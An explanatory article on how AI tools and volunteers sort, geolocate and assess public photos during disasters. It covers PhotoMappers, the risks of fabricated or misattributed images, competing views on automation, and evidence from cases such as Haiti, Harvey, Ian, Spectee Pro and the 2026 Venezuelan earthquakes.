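# AI triage of public images in disasters and the cost of fabricated inputs

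## How public photographs become emergency information

AI triage of public images is the use of artificial intelligence to sort the photos and videos that the public posts or sends in during hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wars, and to help decide which images or reports get attention first and which get none. AI tools can also estimate where a picture was taken (geolocation) and how much damage it shows. Emergency managers value these pictures because they often arrive before aircraft, satellites or inspectors have covered the area. But anyone can post one, and help can go to the wrong place if the picture is fabricated or was taken somewhere else.

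Crisis informatics is the study of how people and institutions produce and use information, including public photographs, in emergencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, citizens set up wikis to collect information about missing people, as Reuter and Kaufhold note in *Crisis Informatics* (2023). Hagar (2012), in *Crisis informatics*, recalls coining the term only later, in 2006, when sociologists had long dominated disaster research. In 2007, Palen and Liu predicted in *Citizen Communications in Crisis* that information technology would let the public take part in disasters on a large scale, and that this would affect official agencies. *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025) points out that their paper never uses the words "social media".

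*Online Social Media in Crisis Events* (Palen, 2008) describes 29 groups on the photo-sharing site Flickr, covering six disasters from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami to the 2007 Southern California wildfires. A few users would open a group as soon as the news broke, and it would fill with pictures of the damage and screenshots of television coverage. Rescue teams can do little with such pictures until someone works out where each one comes from.

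### One photo, eight stages

PhotoMappers, a US volunteer project, turns public photographs into emergency information. GISCorps, which recruits volunteer mapping professionals, and the NAPSG Foundation (the National Alliance for Public Safety GIS, or geographic information systems) have run it since the 2017 hurricane season. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. A resident of a Texas river town, for example, might post a photo of a flooded road with a gas-station sign in the background.

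Photos are not processed until someone activates the project, usually at an emergency manager's request. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made its request for Hurricane Isaias on 9 October 2026, before the storm reached land, according to GISCorps' *2026 PhotoMappers* (2026). NAPSG and GISCorps then check whether enough people are free. Software could watch the news for disasters, but the decision to activate depends mostly on volunteers' availability. Geo Week News' *When the Sky Closes In* (2026) puts the core team at about 15 administrators and the wider pool at 700 volunteers, and quotes the GISCorps coordinator Erin Arkison calling the decision to open a mission to everyone "a little bit of a gut feeling". Once a mission is activated, NAPSG clears out the previous mission's data, moves the maps to the new area and opens a photo queue.

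The next stage is crowdsourcing, in which volunteers search social media and news sites for pictures of conditions on the ground. They may miss the Texas photo. GISCorps' *2025 PhotoMappers* (2025) already credits a partner group, CEDR Digital Corps, with automated search tools. AI could also search the pictures themselves, which would help with a post whose caption is only "unbelievable". It cannot find a photo that nobody took, and Li and colleagues expect places with few photographers to stay underrepresented however fast the processing gets.

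In the triage stage, someone judges whether each picture shows the flood in question and is clear enough to place on a map. The administrators start adding suitable pictures to the queue before the other volunteers join, so that nobody spends time trying to locate irrelevant images. Triage has the longest history of automation of any stage because software can filter out off-topic and duplicate images from tens of thousands of pictures at a time.

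Geolocation is the slow part. A volunteer checks the Texas photo out of the queue and looks for clues such as the course of the road, the brand on the sign, the vegetation, or a town's name in the post. GISCorps (2021) describes volunteers helping one another in a shared Slack channel and uploading the photo with its location through a form. The system that Li and colleagues tested uses a neural network to turn the photo into a list of numbers, does the same for a library of street-level and satellite images with known coordinates, and ranks those images by their similarity to the photo. The correct place was often on the shortlist but not at the top, so Li and colleagues recommend that AI narrow the search and people choose the location. They also tested how well vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text) judged the evidence for a match. The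 models did better with the general layout of roads and buildings than with landmarks and commercial signs, such as the gas-station sign in the Texas photo.

PhotoMappers has worked with automatically generated locations once, after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, when the nonprofit CrisisVenezuela.org supplied a batch of images with possible locations from its own system. GISCorps reports that the images needed careful manual validation because confidence in those coordinates was low. The team mapped 35 photos in three days.

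Once a photo's location is known, it still needs a description of what it shows, a step called semantic enrichment. The main vocabulary for this step is FEMA's list of eight Community Lifelines: safety and security; food, hydration and shelter; health and medical; energy; communications; transportation; hazardous materials; and water systems. The flooded road goes under transportation. A photo of a wrecked house may also get a preliminary damage score. AI could propose both the category and the score, and researchers have worked on damage grading in particular for years.

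In practice, the administrators add much of this information during quality control, when they check each photo's location and relevance. *Crowdsourced Geospatial Data during Disasters*, a poster by NAPSG's Tari Martin (2025), lists one more duty for them, to "ensure falsified/fake photos are not used", but its outline of the process doesn't mention fakes anywhere else. Typhoon Sinlaku hit Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands in April 2026 and Typhoon Bavi followed in July, so the team also had to separate old damage from new by comparing every Bavi damage photo with the ones it had already mapped for Sinlaku. AI could make such comparisons or flag suspicious pictures for a closer look. The poster's future plans include using AI to help with geolocation and removing personal data, but not with spotting fakes.

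PhotoMappers demobilizes when new photos stop appearing or when the requesting agency starts to receive other imagery, such as clear and complete aerial pictures. If cloud spoils the aerial pictures, the project continues. AI could take over little of this stage, but the project's archive is useful for AI research. Li and colleagues built their test set from its 12,663 records, whose locations volunteers had worked out and administrators had vetted.

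Li and colleagues list situational awareness last, although emergency managers can see vetted photos on maps and dashboards during a mission. The Texas photo is now a point on a map with a category attached. The PhotoMappers dashboard is part of the Search and Rescue Common Operating Platform, which all 28 of FEMA's urban search-and-rescue teams use. FEMA analysts also use AI and combine these photos with satellite and aerial images to assess damage remotely. AI could summarise a few hundred points for a duty officer, who would still decide whether to send a truck to that road.

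### From fixed labels to open answers

Software took on parts of this chain long before vision-language models existed. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute built AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), a platform that at first sorted only the text of tweets. As Imran, Castillo and colleagues (2014) explain in *AIDR*, a user enters keywords or a region, and the platform collects matching tweets. Volunteers label a sample, and a classifier learns from those labels to sort the rest, improving as more labels arrive.

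The UN's humanitarian coordination office asked the team to run AIDR after the Pakistan earthquake of September 2013. Volunteers marked about 1,000 tweets as informative or not in roughly six hours. The classifier reached an AUC of up to 80% with only about 200 informative examples to learn from. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks informative tweets above the others; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.) That is a decent result for so few examples, but volunteers had to spend those six hours labelling tweets in the middle of an emergency. They would have to do the same in the next disaster, because a classifier trained on one event was less accurate on another, even a similar one.

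A few years later, *Image4Act* (2017) presented a system that collects images from social media, discards irrelevant and duplicate ones, and grades the damage in the rest. *Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing* (Nguyen, Ofli and colleagues, 2017) described a pipeline of the same design in detail. Its relevance filter removes images such as cartoons, banners and advertisements. To find duplicates, the system computes a perceptual hash of each image, a short fingerprint based on how the image looks, so a cropped or resized copy gets nearly the same fingerprint as the original. A classifier then grades the damage in each remaining image as severe, mild, or little to none.

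Annotators had graded about 34,600 images from four disasters for damage, but not for relevance. To build the relevance filter, the researchers took VGG-16, a network that could already recognise a thousand kinds of everyday object, and ran it on the images with no damage. They counted an image as irrelevant if the network detected websites, suits, menus, televisions or other things common in junk images. They then trained the same network further on those examples, with an equal number of damage photos for contrast.

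Hurricane Harvey gave the image pipeline a large live test in 2017. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (2017) collected more than 4 million tweets, of which about 300,000 carried a link to an image. More than 210,000 of those links were duplicates. Of the roughly 90,000 that were left, the classifier put almost 86% in the no-damage grade, 10% in mild and about 4% in severe. These shares are the classifier's own output and include its mistakes, but even a rough version of them explains why no one wanted to do the sorting by hand. Duplicates were again the bulk of the haul two years later, in Hurricane Dorian, where *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* counted *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* (2020)

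 119,767 unique images among 279,819 downloads.

The institute acknowledged that the best results need labelled images from the disaster at hand, because rubble from brick houses looks different from rubble from wooden ones. In the first hours, there may be no such images. Fixed grades are another limit, because a classifier can give only the answers its designers listed. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to count signs of smoke on a building as no damage, so finding fires would have required new labels and retraining.

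With a vision-language model, the user types a question instead. *ZeShot-VQA* (Karimi and Rahnemoonfar, 2025) contrasts this with older question-answering systems for disaster images, which picked from a predefined list of answers. Vision-language models accept open questions and often need no extra training for the task. An officer could ask what is written on the sign in the Texas photo, then whether the water covers both lanes. Such models can also give their reasons in words, as *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) notes, and a reviewer can check those reasons against the picture.

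They also fail in new ways. The old three-grade classifier could misjudge a damaged house, but it could not report an object that wasn't there. Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026) warn in *DisasterVLG* of models that report objects that are not in the picture and give confident wrong answers. Their dataset of 1.2 million disaster images therefore includes questions about absent things, such as fire trucks in a scene without any, and notes on what each picture leaves uncertain.

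None of these steps verifies that a picture accurately shows the current disaster. A relevance filter passes a convincing fake image of a flood because it looks like a flood. A duplicate filter only catches copies of images already in the collection, so it treats an old photo as new if that photo hasn't been collected before.

### False pictures and true ones

A fabricated image is one that someone has generated or edited, with AI or by hand, to show something that did not happen. A misattributed image is a real one presented with the wrong place, date or event. Cropping or brightening a genuine flood photo does not make it fabricated or misattributed. Misattribution requires no skill or bad intent. A picture of April's typhoon damage on Guam, posted in July as damage from the new storm, would be misattributed even if the person had posted it by mistake.

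Checking such pictures involves two easily confused properties, provenance and veracity. Provenance is where an image came from and how it was made. Veracity is whether what an image or post claims is true, regardless of who or what made it. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of AI-written disaster posts, separates the two with cases such as a person posting a false rumour that a bridge has collapsed and a flood victim using AI to translate a true plea for help. A filter that rejected machine-written posts would remove the victim's plea but keep the rumour.

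A real flood photo from another year can also circulate with a caption dating it to this morning. A test for AI generation correctly finds nothing, but the caption is still false. The other half of provenance, tracing the photo to its first appearance online, is more useful here because it would reveal the date. The duty officer wants to know whether the road is under water now, which calls for corroboration. That support must come from a source independent of the first, such as a river gauge or a second resident's picture from another angle, so forty reposts of the same photo do not count.

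### False alarms and misses

The process involves deciding whether to act on a report and whether to flag an image as fake. Either decision can produce a false alarm or a miss, but the consequences of these errors differ between the two decisions.

| Decision | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act on a report | A crew goes to a road that is dry | Nobody goes to a road where people are stranded |
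| Whether to flag an image as fake | A reviewer or a detector flags a genuine photo | A fabricated photo passes as genuine |

One error can lead to another. If a reviewer wrongly flags a genuine photo of stranded people and removes it, responders may miss those people. Zhou and Zhan raise the same danger for text, where a detector used to reject reports may suppress legitimate ones. A fabricated photo that slips through can send a crew out for nothing, although a fabricated picture of a street that really is flooded would bring the crew to the right place. A genuine photo of last year's flood can also cause a wasted trip, even though a detector of fabricated images was right to pass it. Triage software can also cause responders to miss an emergency without anyone judging the photo, if it ranks an urgent picture so low that nobody opens it.

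Setting a detector's threshold involves a trade-off between missing fakes and flagging genuine photos, and that trade-off depends heavily on how common fakes are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 photos in 1,000 are fabricated, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 9 fabricated photos and about 50 genuine ones, so more than four out of five of its warnings are false alarms, and each false alarm may concern somebody who needs help.

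## Three views on using AI to sort disaster images

Agencies that take in public images must decide how much of the sorting to leave to software and how much proof they need before sending a crew. Some researchers would automate as much of the sorting as they can, because people cannot keep up with the number of images. Many responders act only on what an official source or their own staff have confirmed. A third group would have AI propose answers and leave the hard or high-stakes cases to people. The groups overlap, and several researchers have written some papers that favor automation and others that favor human review.

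### Automate widely

The first argument for wide automation is the number of images. Hurricane Dorian produced about 120,000 unique images. Li and colleagues recount that PhotoMappers volunteers located 457 images in three days during Hurricane Ian in 2022. At that pace, locating 120,000 would take more than two years. Most of those images would never need locating, but somebody has to find the few that do, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute wants software to find them.

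Muhammad Imran and Ferda Ofli, two of the institute's researchers, have made this case for years. *Incidents1M* (2022), which they co-wrote, describes manual processing as "costly and often inefficient". Nguyen and colleagues write that volunteers' time and motivation are "neither infinite nor free". Every crowdsourcing effort uses some of an organisation's budget and its volunteers' goodwill, and volunteers who have to delete irrelevant images, such as cartoons, have less time to review images of real damage, such as a collapsed bridge.

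For their latest dataset, Imran, Ofli, Diba and colleagues used disaster keywords to collect more than 7 million images posted on Twitter between 2018 and 2023. Software removed about 2 million duplicates. A vision-language model then screened the other 5 million and kept 1.2 million, so roughly five of every six images were either duplicates or classified by the model as not showing a disaster. The team was building a dataset rather than responding to an emergency, but a response team that searched by keyword could expect to discard a similar share.

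In *Decoding the Disaster*, Yin, Deuser and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from filtering photos to locating them and assessing damage. Their system, GRDisaster, suggests where a photo was taken, has a vision-language model compare it with street-level and satellite images of that place, then grades the visible damage and gives a short reason for the grade. They call manual work a major bottleneck. Photos from the first hours often lack reliable coordinates because satellite navigation signals are poor, the file has lost its metadata or the user gave the wrong place. Satellite images can miss the detail of a blocked street, even when they arrive in time.

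Speed matters because a photo of people on a roof is most useful in the first few hours. A rough answer in that time may save someone who could not be saved by waiting a day for a careful one.

The people who build these systems acknowledge their limits. Diba and colleagues found that their models' errors cluster among kinds of damage that look alike, such as earthquake damage and other structural damage in cities, and that accuracy carries over to some regions better than others. Yin and colleagues point out that a single photo can't show hidden structural damage, whether a facility still works, or how the event is developing. For example, standing water may be clearly visible in a photo, but not whether a truck could get through it. Their reference pictures may also be out of date. They want users to treat the output as "decision support rather than autonomous conclusions", and they want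 experts to step in when the evidence conflicts.

*Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency*, a survey by Imran and three colleagues, already warned in 2014 that systems which accept the public's posts are "always exposed to abuse" and recommended combining automatic and manual checks.

Even the strongest supporters of automation keep people involved. *Rapid Damage Assessment Using Social Media Images* reports that when the institute's system processed the Dorian images, experts reviewed about 29,000 of some 280,000 during the disaster, or about one in ten. In practice, wide automation means that software handles most images without expert review and also determines which ones no one opens.

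### Act only on official confirmation

Few emergency managers appear willing to ignore public images altogether. Official statements that seem close to this position are narrower in scope. FEMA's *Social Media Policies* tells people to call 911 or alert local authorities rather than report emergencies through FEMA's own social media accounts, but FEMA also asks PhotoMappers for public photos. In October 2024, the North Carolina Department of Public Safety (2024) warned residents, not its own crews, about AI-generated images showing made-up conditions on the ground and urged them to rely on official sources. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a working group on social media in 2010, and DHS's *Countering False Info on Social Media in Disasters* describes the group's mission as advising responders on the "safe and sustainable use" of social media.

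Responders hold a narrower view, that a post can prompt a check but isn't enough by itself to send a crew. Snyder, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019) interviewed 13 US first responders, eight from law enforcement and five from the Coast Guard, for *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics*. Almost all of them said they took no direct action based on social media alone. Some gave the legal reason that police cannot get a warrant based on a post, and others doubted the accuracy of what they read. Instead, they would contact another agency or send somebody to look. The person sent to verify a post could also help on arrival, so a post about a car stranded in floodwater might still bring a rescuer.

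None of the 13 interviewees recalled a wrong action based on social media, and many credited the rule requiring confirmation. This is the best evidence for such a rule, but it is weak. The interviewees were few and were judging their own record. All had been introduced to the researchers' own monitoring tool, which mainly analysed tweets rather than pictures. The interviews also took place before anyone could make a convincing flood photo by typing a sentence.

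Posts also leave out details responders need. Snyder's interviewees complained that a post about a power cut doesn't show how many houses have lost power or whether a fallen line is the cause. A dispatcher can ask a caller for the address and the number of people trapped. Sensors have a different advantage, since posting a picture can't change a river gauge's reading.

An emergency office with nobody free to verify photos may do better to wait for phone calls. In 2022, *Engage and Mobilize!* surveyed emergency staff in the United States and Europe and analysed 153 responses. When asked for the most critical barrier to using social media in emergency operations centres, 36% chose a lack of staff or management support and 29% chose unverified information. York University's *AI generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* (2025) also points to considerable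 gaps in agencies' skills for countering misinformation. In *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, Bittle (2026) reports that rumours are spreading too fast for emergency managers and slowing relief, though he writes about rumours in general, not image sorting.

However, the survey doesn't support excluding the images. Most respondents gave social media the top rating for judging a disaster's extent and impact. They were less sure of its value for determining what victims need. These ratings are consistent with using public posts for an overview and other sources to decide where to send each truck.

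In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, Beaty (2025) wants platforms to slow the spread of posts about a hazard in the affected region, put official alerts at the top of searches, and prominently display signed records of how an image was made. He also wants public agencies to publish their own signed images. But he rejects any attempt to "dam the entire river", and writes that posts have helped responders find stranded people.

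The main objection is that official channels fail too. Five of Snyder's 13 interviewees said that social media was often more up to date than official sources. *World Disasters Report 2026*, from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes the state as the primary source of official communication in an emergency, but adds that some authorities have withheld or delayed critical information or put out misleading accounts. Beaty notes that government channels have posted AI misinformation in recent conflicts. Where authorities are hiding the damage or the phone network is down, requiring official confirmation can leave people waiting because nobody is authorized to send help.

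### Let AI propose and people decide

Li and colleagues argue for letting a person choose from the software's shortlist. The layout of roads and buildings, which the models handled better, often survives a disaster, but the shop sign or landmark that would identify the right street among five similar ones may be under water. A volunteer can combine several faint clues and reject a match that merely looks plausible. Li and colleagues compare this to "tipping and cueing" in intelligence work, where software flags an area and an analyst examines it.

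They have two further worries about leaving the choice to software. Its accuracy varied from year to year and between types of disaster, so a manager who plans around the average may send crews on a detour when accuracy drops. The software may also work best in well-mapped cities, so relying on it alone could draw help towards places that are easy to recognise and away from rural or poorer areas with few pictures to match against.

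The system would show several candidate places, each beside the street-level and satellite pictures that support it. Image matching, which takes little computing power, would handle routine photos, and more computationally demanding reasoning models would work on the ambiguous ones. A person would review consequential cases and those with weak or conflicting evidence before they reached an operational map.

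This design is sensible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it. They counted the volunteers' vetted locations as correct, so their experiment could not measure how often volunteers were wrong, or whether a shortlist helps them work faster or better. They also say the arrangement would not eliminate error.

A picture can also be fake even when its location is correct. If someone edits floodwater into a photo of a real street, the photo is still easy to match to that street. Zhou and Zhan address this problem by imagining a fake post about residents trapped at a plausible address, which a sorting system turns into a stop on a rescue route. A batch of such posts would look like many people needing help in one area and could draw boats away from people who were really trapped.

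They propose trusting claims that other evidence corroborates and sources that someone can hold to account, whatever the writing style. They would still allow an AI-text detector as one uncertain signal, provided that its uncertainty is visible and the system can decline to judge. They tested only text, and off-the-shelf detectors did about as well as chance. They suggest checking posts against images, among other evidence, but images help only if they are reliable.

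This approach differs from wide automation in degree, and four of GRDisaster's eight authors, including Wenping Yin and Hao Li, also wrote the PhotoMappers study. Under wide automation, an image moves through the system unless somebody picks it out for checking, while Li and colleagues would hold an uncertain or consequential image until a person has looked at it. This approach and official confirmation differ on what counts as enough support. Two residents' independent photos of the same flooded road might satisfy Zhou and Zhan's test, but most of Snyder's interviewees would still want to call the roads department or send a patrol.

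### Five questions that divide them

Which view fits best depends on whether public images change decisions in time. If they regularly reach responders before calls and patrols do, and lead them to act differently, every hour spent sorting delays the response and the case for wide automation grows. If they mostly repeat what dispatchers already know, agencies lose little by requiring official confirmation. Human review fits best between these cases, when images add useful information that can wait for a person to check it.

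How accurately AI needs to read the images depends on the use. A rough map of the worst-hit districts can still be useful with errors that would send rescuers to the wrong address. High accuracy across new places and new kinds of disaster would favour wide automation. If the right answer is usually on the system's shortlist but not at the top, a person needs to pick it out. If the right answer is often missing, the shortlist misleads the reviewer, and relying on official confirmation is safer.

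The harm from fabricated images that matters most here is to responders' decisions, which is separate from confusion among the public. The case for wide automation depends on this harm being rare and minor, such as an occasional wasted trip. If fabricated images often diverted crews, that would be a strong argument for official confirmation. If the harm is rare but occasionally severe, it makes sense for reviewers to focus on the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

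The choice among the three views depends partly on who can identify fabricated images. A detector that caught nearly all of them and seldom flagged genuine photos would remove a large obstacle to wide automation, although misattributed images would remain. If identifying fabrications takes a person who can trace an image's history and look for corroboration, human review has the advantage. If neither software nor people can identify them before a crew has to leave, responders have to confirm the event through official channels.

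Li and colleagues' proposal depends above all on whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of images in a disaster and still catch the software's mistakes. Reviewers who approve whatever the software suggests would turn the proposal into wide automation in practice, and reviewers who fall behind would leave urgent photos unopened. An agency with either problem would have to switch to wide automation if the software is accurate enough without reviewers, or to official confirmation if it isn't.

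## What public images have added to disaster response

Evidence that public images have helped responders may show only that somebody collected the images, or it may also show that somebody mapped them, that an agency looked at them, or that an agency changed a decision because of them. Volunteers and researchers keep good records of collecting and mapping because they do that work themselves. Few agencies publish which photo led them to send a truck, so there is little evidence of changed decisions, even where images may have changed them.

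| Case | Material | Collected | Mapped | Agency looked at it | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | Text messages and social media posts | Yes | Yes, during the response | Yes, some responders | Yes, but stated only in general terms |
| Rescue requests in Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | Posts with addresses | Yes | Yes, by researchers afterwards | No evidence | No evidence |
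| PhotoMappers in Hurricane Ian, 2022 | Photos | Yes | Yes, 457 in three days | Stated for PhotoMappers missions in general | No evidence |
| Other PhotoMappers missions | Photos | Yes | Yes | Yes | One clear case, in Pennsylvania |
| Spectee Pro in Japan and the Philippines | Posts, photos, cameras and other data | Yes | Yes, with AI | Agencies have accounts and run drills | No evidence |

### Haiti and Harvey

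Haiti is the usual precedent for crisis mapping, but volunteers mapped mainly text in that response. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck on 12 January 2010 and killed more than 230,000 people. Within hours, volunteers at Tufts University's Fletcher School in Massachusetts put up a live map of reports. They used Ushahidi, a free platform that activists had first used to document violence after Kenya's 2007 election. Meier and Munro, who took part in the Haiti work, write that a few days later a coalition set up a short phone number for text messages.

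The volunteers searched the internet and social media for anything that responders could act on. According to The Communication Initiative, if a report named a place, they found its coordinates in Google Earth or OpenStreetMap and plotted it on a map. The points marked trapped people, medical emergencies, and requests for food, water and shelter.

The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010) states in general terms that responders on the ground soon began to use these reports in deciding how, when and where to direct resources. Nieman Lab's *A year later, lessons for the media from the Haiti earthquake response* (2011) quotes a less favorable Knight Foundation report, which said that "limited numbers" of responders tried to use crowdsourced information in their decisions. The foundation had funded Ushahidi, so it had no obvious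 reason to understate the map's usefulness. Both accounts can be true if a minority of responders used the map.

The form of the data may have been part of the problem. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action*, Ushahidi and other mapping groups worked with established aid organisations after Haiti on protocols for supplying the type of data those organisations needed. They also helped set up a standing group of trained volunteers who could start work before a larger community assembled.

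When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, residents posted requests for rescue that included their addresses. Researchers later mapped where and when the requests appeared and studied the communities they came from. Others built VictimFinder, a text classifier that picks rescue requests out of a stream of mostly irrelevant posts so that software can extract the addresses and map them. Zhou and Zhan, who review this work, give VictimFinder's F1 score as 0.919. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were real requests with the share of real requests that the classifier flagged. A perfect score is 1.

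That is a good score, and a boat crew needs addresses from people asking for help. The researchers mapped the requests after the flood, though, and an F1 score measures agreement with labels rather than how many people were reached. The Harvey work shows that useful information was publicly available, but it leaves open whether any agency found it in time or already had the same address from a phone call.

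Neither Haiti nor Harvey is good evidence for AI triage of images. The Daily Climate's *AI tools show promise — and limits — in fighting false information during disasters* reports researchers' view that both demonstrated how AI could direct emergency resources more efficiently, but in Haiti volunteers monitored and sorted the reports manually. The United States Institute of Peace names verifying and triaging the large number of reports as the project's biggest difficulty.

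Success with text also doesn't carry over to photos. Someone texting can report that four people are alive under a named school. A photo of the same school shows that it has collapsed, but not whether anyone is inside, and it identifies the school only if there is a sign. Photos are better for showing how bad something is, such as how deep the water is, whether a bridge still has its deck, or how much of a street is gone.

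### PhotoMappers from Ian to Jamaica

Hurricane Ian made landfall near Fort Myers, Florida, on 28 September 2022. The PhotoMappers team had already prepared when it received its request early that morning. More than 40 volunteers located the 457 images in three days, following the storm from Florida through the Carolinas to Virginia. The mapping-software company Esri built a prototype viewer so that emergency managers could watch the photos come in.

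NOAA (2022), the US weather and ocean agency, photographed the damage from the air between 29 September and 3 October. The volunteers had started about a day earlier, and they worked at the same time as the aircraft for two days before stopping on the evening of 30 September.

Drones and ground teams worked on a larger scale. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (2023) reports 281 drone flights in support of 44 missions at Ian, more flights than at any previously documented disaster, compared with 112 at Harvey. Esri (2022) reports that Florida's search-and-rescue teams spent two weeks on a wide-area search. GISCorps states that emergency managers and first responders view the project's vetted photos, but its account of Ian does not mention any decision that changed because of one of those 457 images.

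The clearest case of public photos changing a decision comes from a smaller disaster. After one activation, Pennsylvania's emergency management agency wrote that it had been able to "find an area with significant damage because of #PhotoMapper" and had sent staff there to help residents recover. The storm had hit a county with very few full-time emergency staff, who were working overtime to assess the damage. The help was for recovery rather than rescue, and the evidence is a short statement in Geo Week News that doesn't identify the storm or the date.

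The same article also makes some weaker claims that the photos helped. During Hurricane Idalia, FEMA's geospatial office confirmed that it was using them for damage assessments because few other images were available. Erin Arkison of GISCorps says the photos helped support disaster declarations for counties in Georgia but were probably not the only evidence. A disaster declaration affects who gets public money, so photos can matter even if they arrive too late for a rescue.

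Search-and-rescue teams appear to use the photos mainly to prepare. Jamaica's government asked for help before Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, and 38 people located 168 images over five days. GISCorps reports that the images gave teams context for their deployments. Martin likewise describes the project as remote reconnaissance, so that teams know the conditions before they go. For example, a team that sees a metre of water in a photo may bring a boat, though its destination may already have been decided.

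In March 2026, floods in Hawaii destroyed US Geological Survey (USGS) water gauges. Field crews normally use readings from those gauges to decide where to look for high-water marks, the lines of mud and debris left at a flood's highest level. USGS therefore asked PhotoMappers for photos of the peak flows and the marks, and within six days GISCorps had mapped 43 that met the agency's specifications.

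Demand for the photos has continued, with FEMA asking for five activations between July and October 2026, for Typhoon Bavi, flooding in Texas and Hurricanes Lala, Lowell and Isaias. These repeated requests suggest that the agency learned something from earlier missions. But because volunteers do the work, FEMA could reasonably ask even when it expects to learn only a little.

### An AI service in use: Spectee Pro

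PhotoMappers relies on people to place its photos. Spectee Pro, from the Tokyo company Spectee, is the best-documented recent service that uses AI to process public images for government agencies. According to the Government of Japan's *Next Gen Disaster Tech* (2025), Spectee's chief executive, Kenjiro Murakami, had the idea while volunteering after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, when he found social media more reliable than the mainstream media for news of damage and supplies.

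The software applies image and language analysis to social media posts and combines the results with weather data, satellite images, road and river cameras, and location data from vehicles. According to the company's slides for UNCRD (2025), a United Nations centre for regional development, it also uses posted images to estimate how far a flood extends. A team on duty re-checks the AI's judgments before the information goes out through a dashboard, phone notifications and email, according to *Up-and-coming Japanese startup launched AI-powered disaster management tech* by JICA, Japan's development agency. JICA has backed the service's introduction in the Philippines.

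By July 2024, Spectee had more than 1,000 contracts in Japan with local governments, broadcasters, manufacturers and logistics firms. Philippine government agencies were using more than 120 Spectee licences when Typhoon Bavi crossed the region in July 2026. JStories' *One typhoon, four warning systems* (2026) reports that many Japanese customers rely on the service for their first notice of an incident, and that company officials were confident it had helped to limit Bavi's damage. The article also notes that no third-party study has yet shown the alerts reducing casualties or damage.

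Contracts and accounts show that users have access to the service. The Japanese contracts are stronger evidence of its value because customers keep paying for them, whereas Spectee gave its Philippine users free accounts until May 2026, GMA Network reported. Japanese cities have also used the service in disaster drills, including one in Nagoya. A drill shows that staff can use the dashboard in a rehearsal, but not that it would alert them to a real flood before someone phoned to report it.

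Even if a decision were documented, it would be hard to tell how much public photos contributed to it. An alert about a flooded underpass might draw on a post, a road camera and data from stopped cars, when the camera alone might have been enough. To measure what the photos add, Spectee or a customer would have to record which source first triggered each alert and whether anyone had already reported the incident. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

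### What other sources can show, and when

Several kinds of information about the Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026 arrived at different speeds, which allows a comparison. The fastest were model estimates of impacts and needs, which the Pacific Disaster Center, a research centre at the University of Hawaii, issued six minutes after the earthquakes. Goering (2026), in *Saving lives during Venezuela's twin earthquake catastrophe*, reports that the centre's assessments helped to rank the hardest-hit areas while ground reports were still hours away. This is the centre's own account of its work. Such an estimate can identify a hard-hit district, but someone still has to find out which buildings fell.

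Residents then built websites to report collapsed buildings and missing relatives. The best known, Terremoto Venezuela, supplied data to a shared map that sorted buildings into total loss, severe damage and partial damage. Others posted urgent calls for rescuers on TikTok, Instagram and X, as *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (Global Voices, 2026) describes. The government began issuing bulletins on the fourth day, and the mapping team then showed residents' reports and official figures side by side. This account comes from *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage* (Cox, 2026), which Esri published about work led by its own Venezuelan distributor. An agency that waited for official figures would have waited for most of the 72 hours in which rescuers expect to find survivors. But these were largely reports about buildings and people,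 so the case is stronger evidence for the value of public reporting in general than for the value of photos.

Clouds blocked the satellites' view at first. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and NASA used a radar pass on 25 June to estimate that about 58,870 buildings were probably damaged or destroyed. Zol FM's *Sismo en Venezuela* (2026) reported that NASA called the result preliminary and unvalidated. In dense housing, buildings can hide damage from radar. The satellite company Synspective gives this as a reason for combining its flood maps with Spectee's analysis of social media.

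Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used AI damage maps based on satellite images to identify heavily affected areas in Venezuela and prioritise assistance, according to a Microsoft report summarised in Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). This is a company's account at second hand, but it describes a more direct effect on aid work than anything published about AI and public photos in the same disaster.

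PhotoMappers joined the Venezuelan response on 3 July, nine days after the earthquakes, and its 35 photos came too late for most rescues. Some people were rescued after the usual 72-hour window, including a security guard freed after eight days, but rescuers had made contact with him four days earlier. International teams searched building by building with dogs, listening devices and cameras, which street photos cannot replace. But field surveys are a slow way to measure all the damage, and UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) reports that traditional damage assessments take weeks or sometimes months.

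Public photos are most likely to add something between a disaster and the first clear aerial or satellite images. In Hurricane Helene in 2024, PhotoMappers mapped 677 photos while persistent cloud delayed aerial photography. After Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026, cloud and distance prevented immediate aerial or satellite surveys, and volunteers located 184 photos in five days. During the central Texas floods of July 2025, nine people mapped 86 photos while cloud delayed larger imagery efforts. Emergency calls don't depend on the weather either, but a caller normally reports one emergency at one address, while a few dozen photos along a river can show a manager which crossings are out.

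### Empty areas on the map

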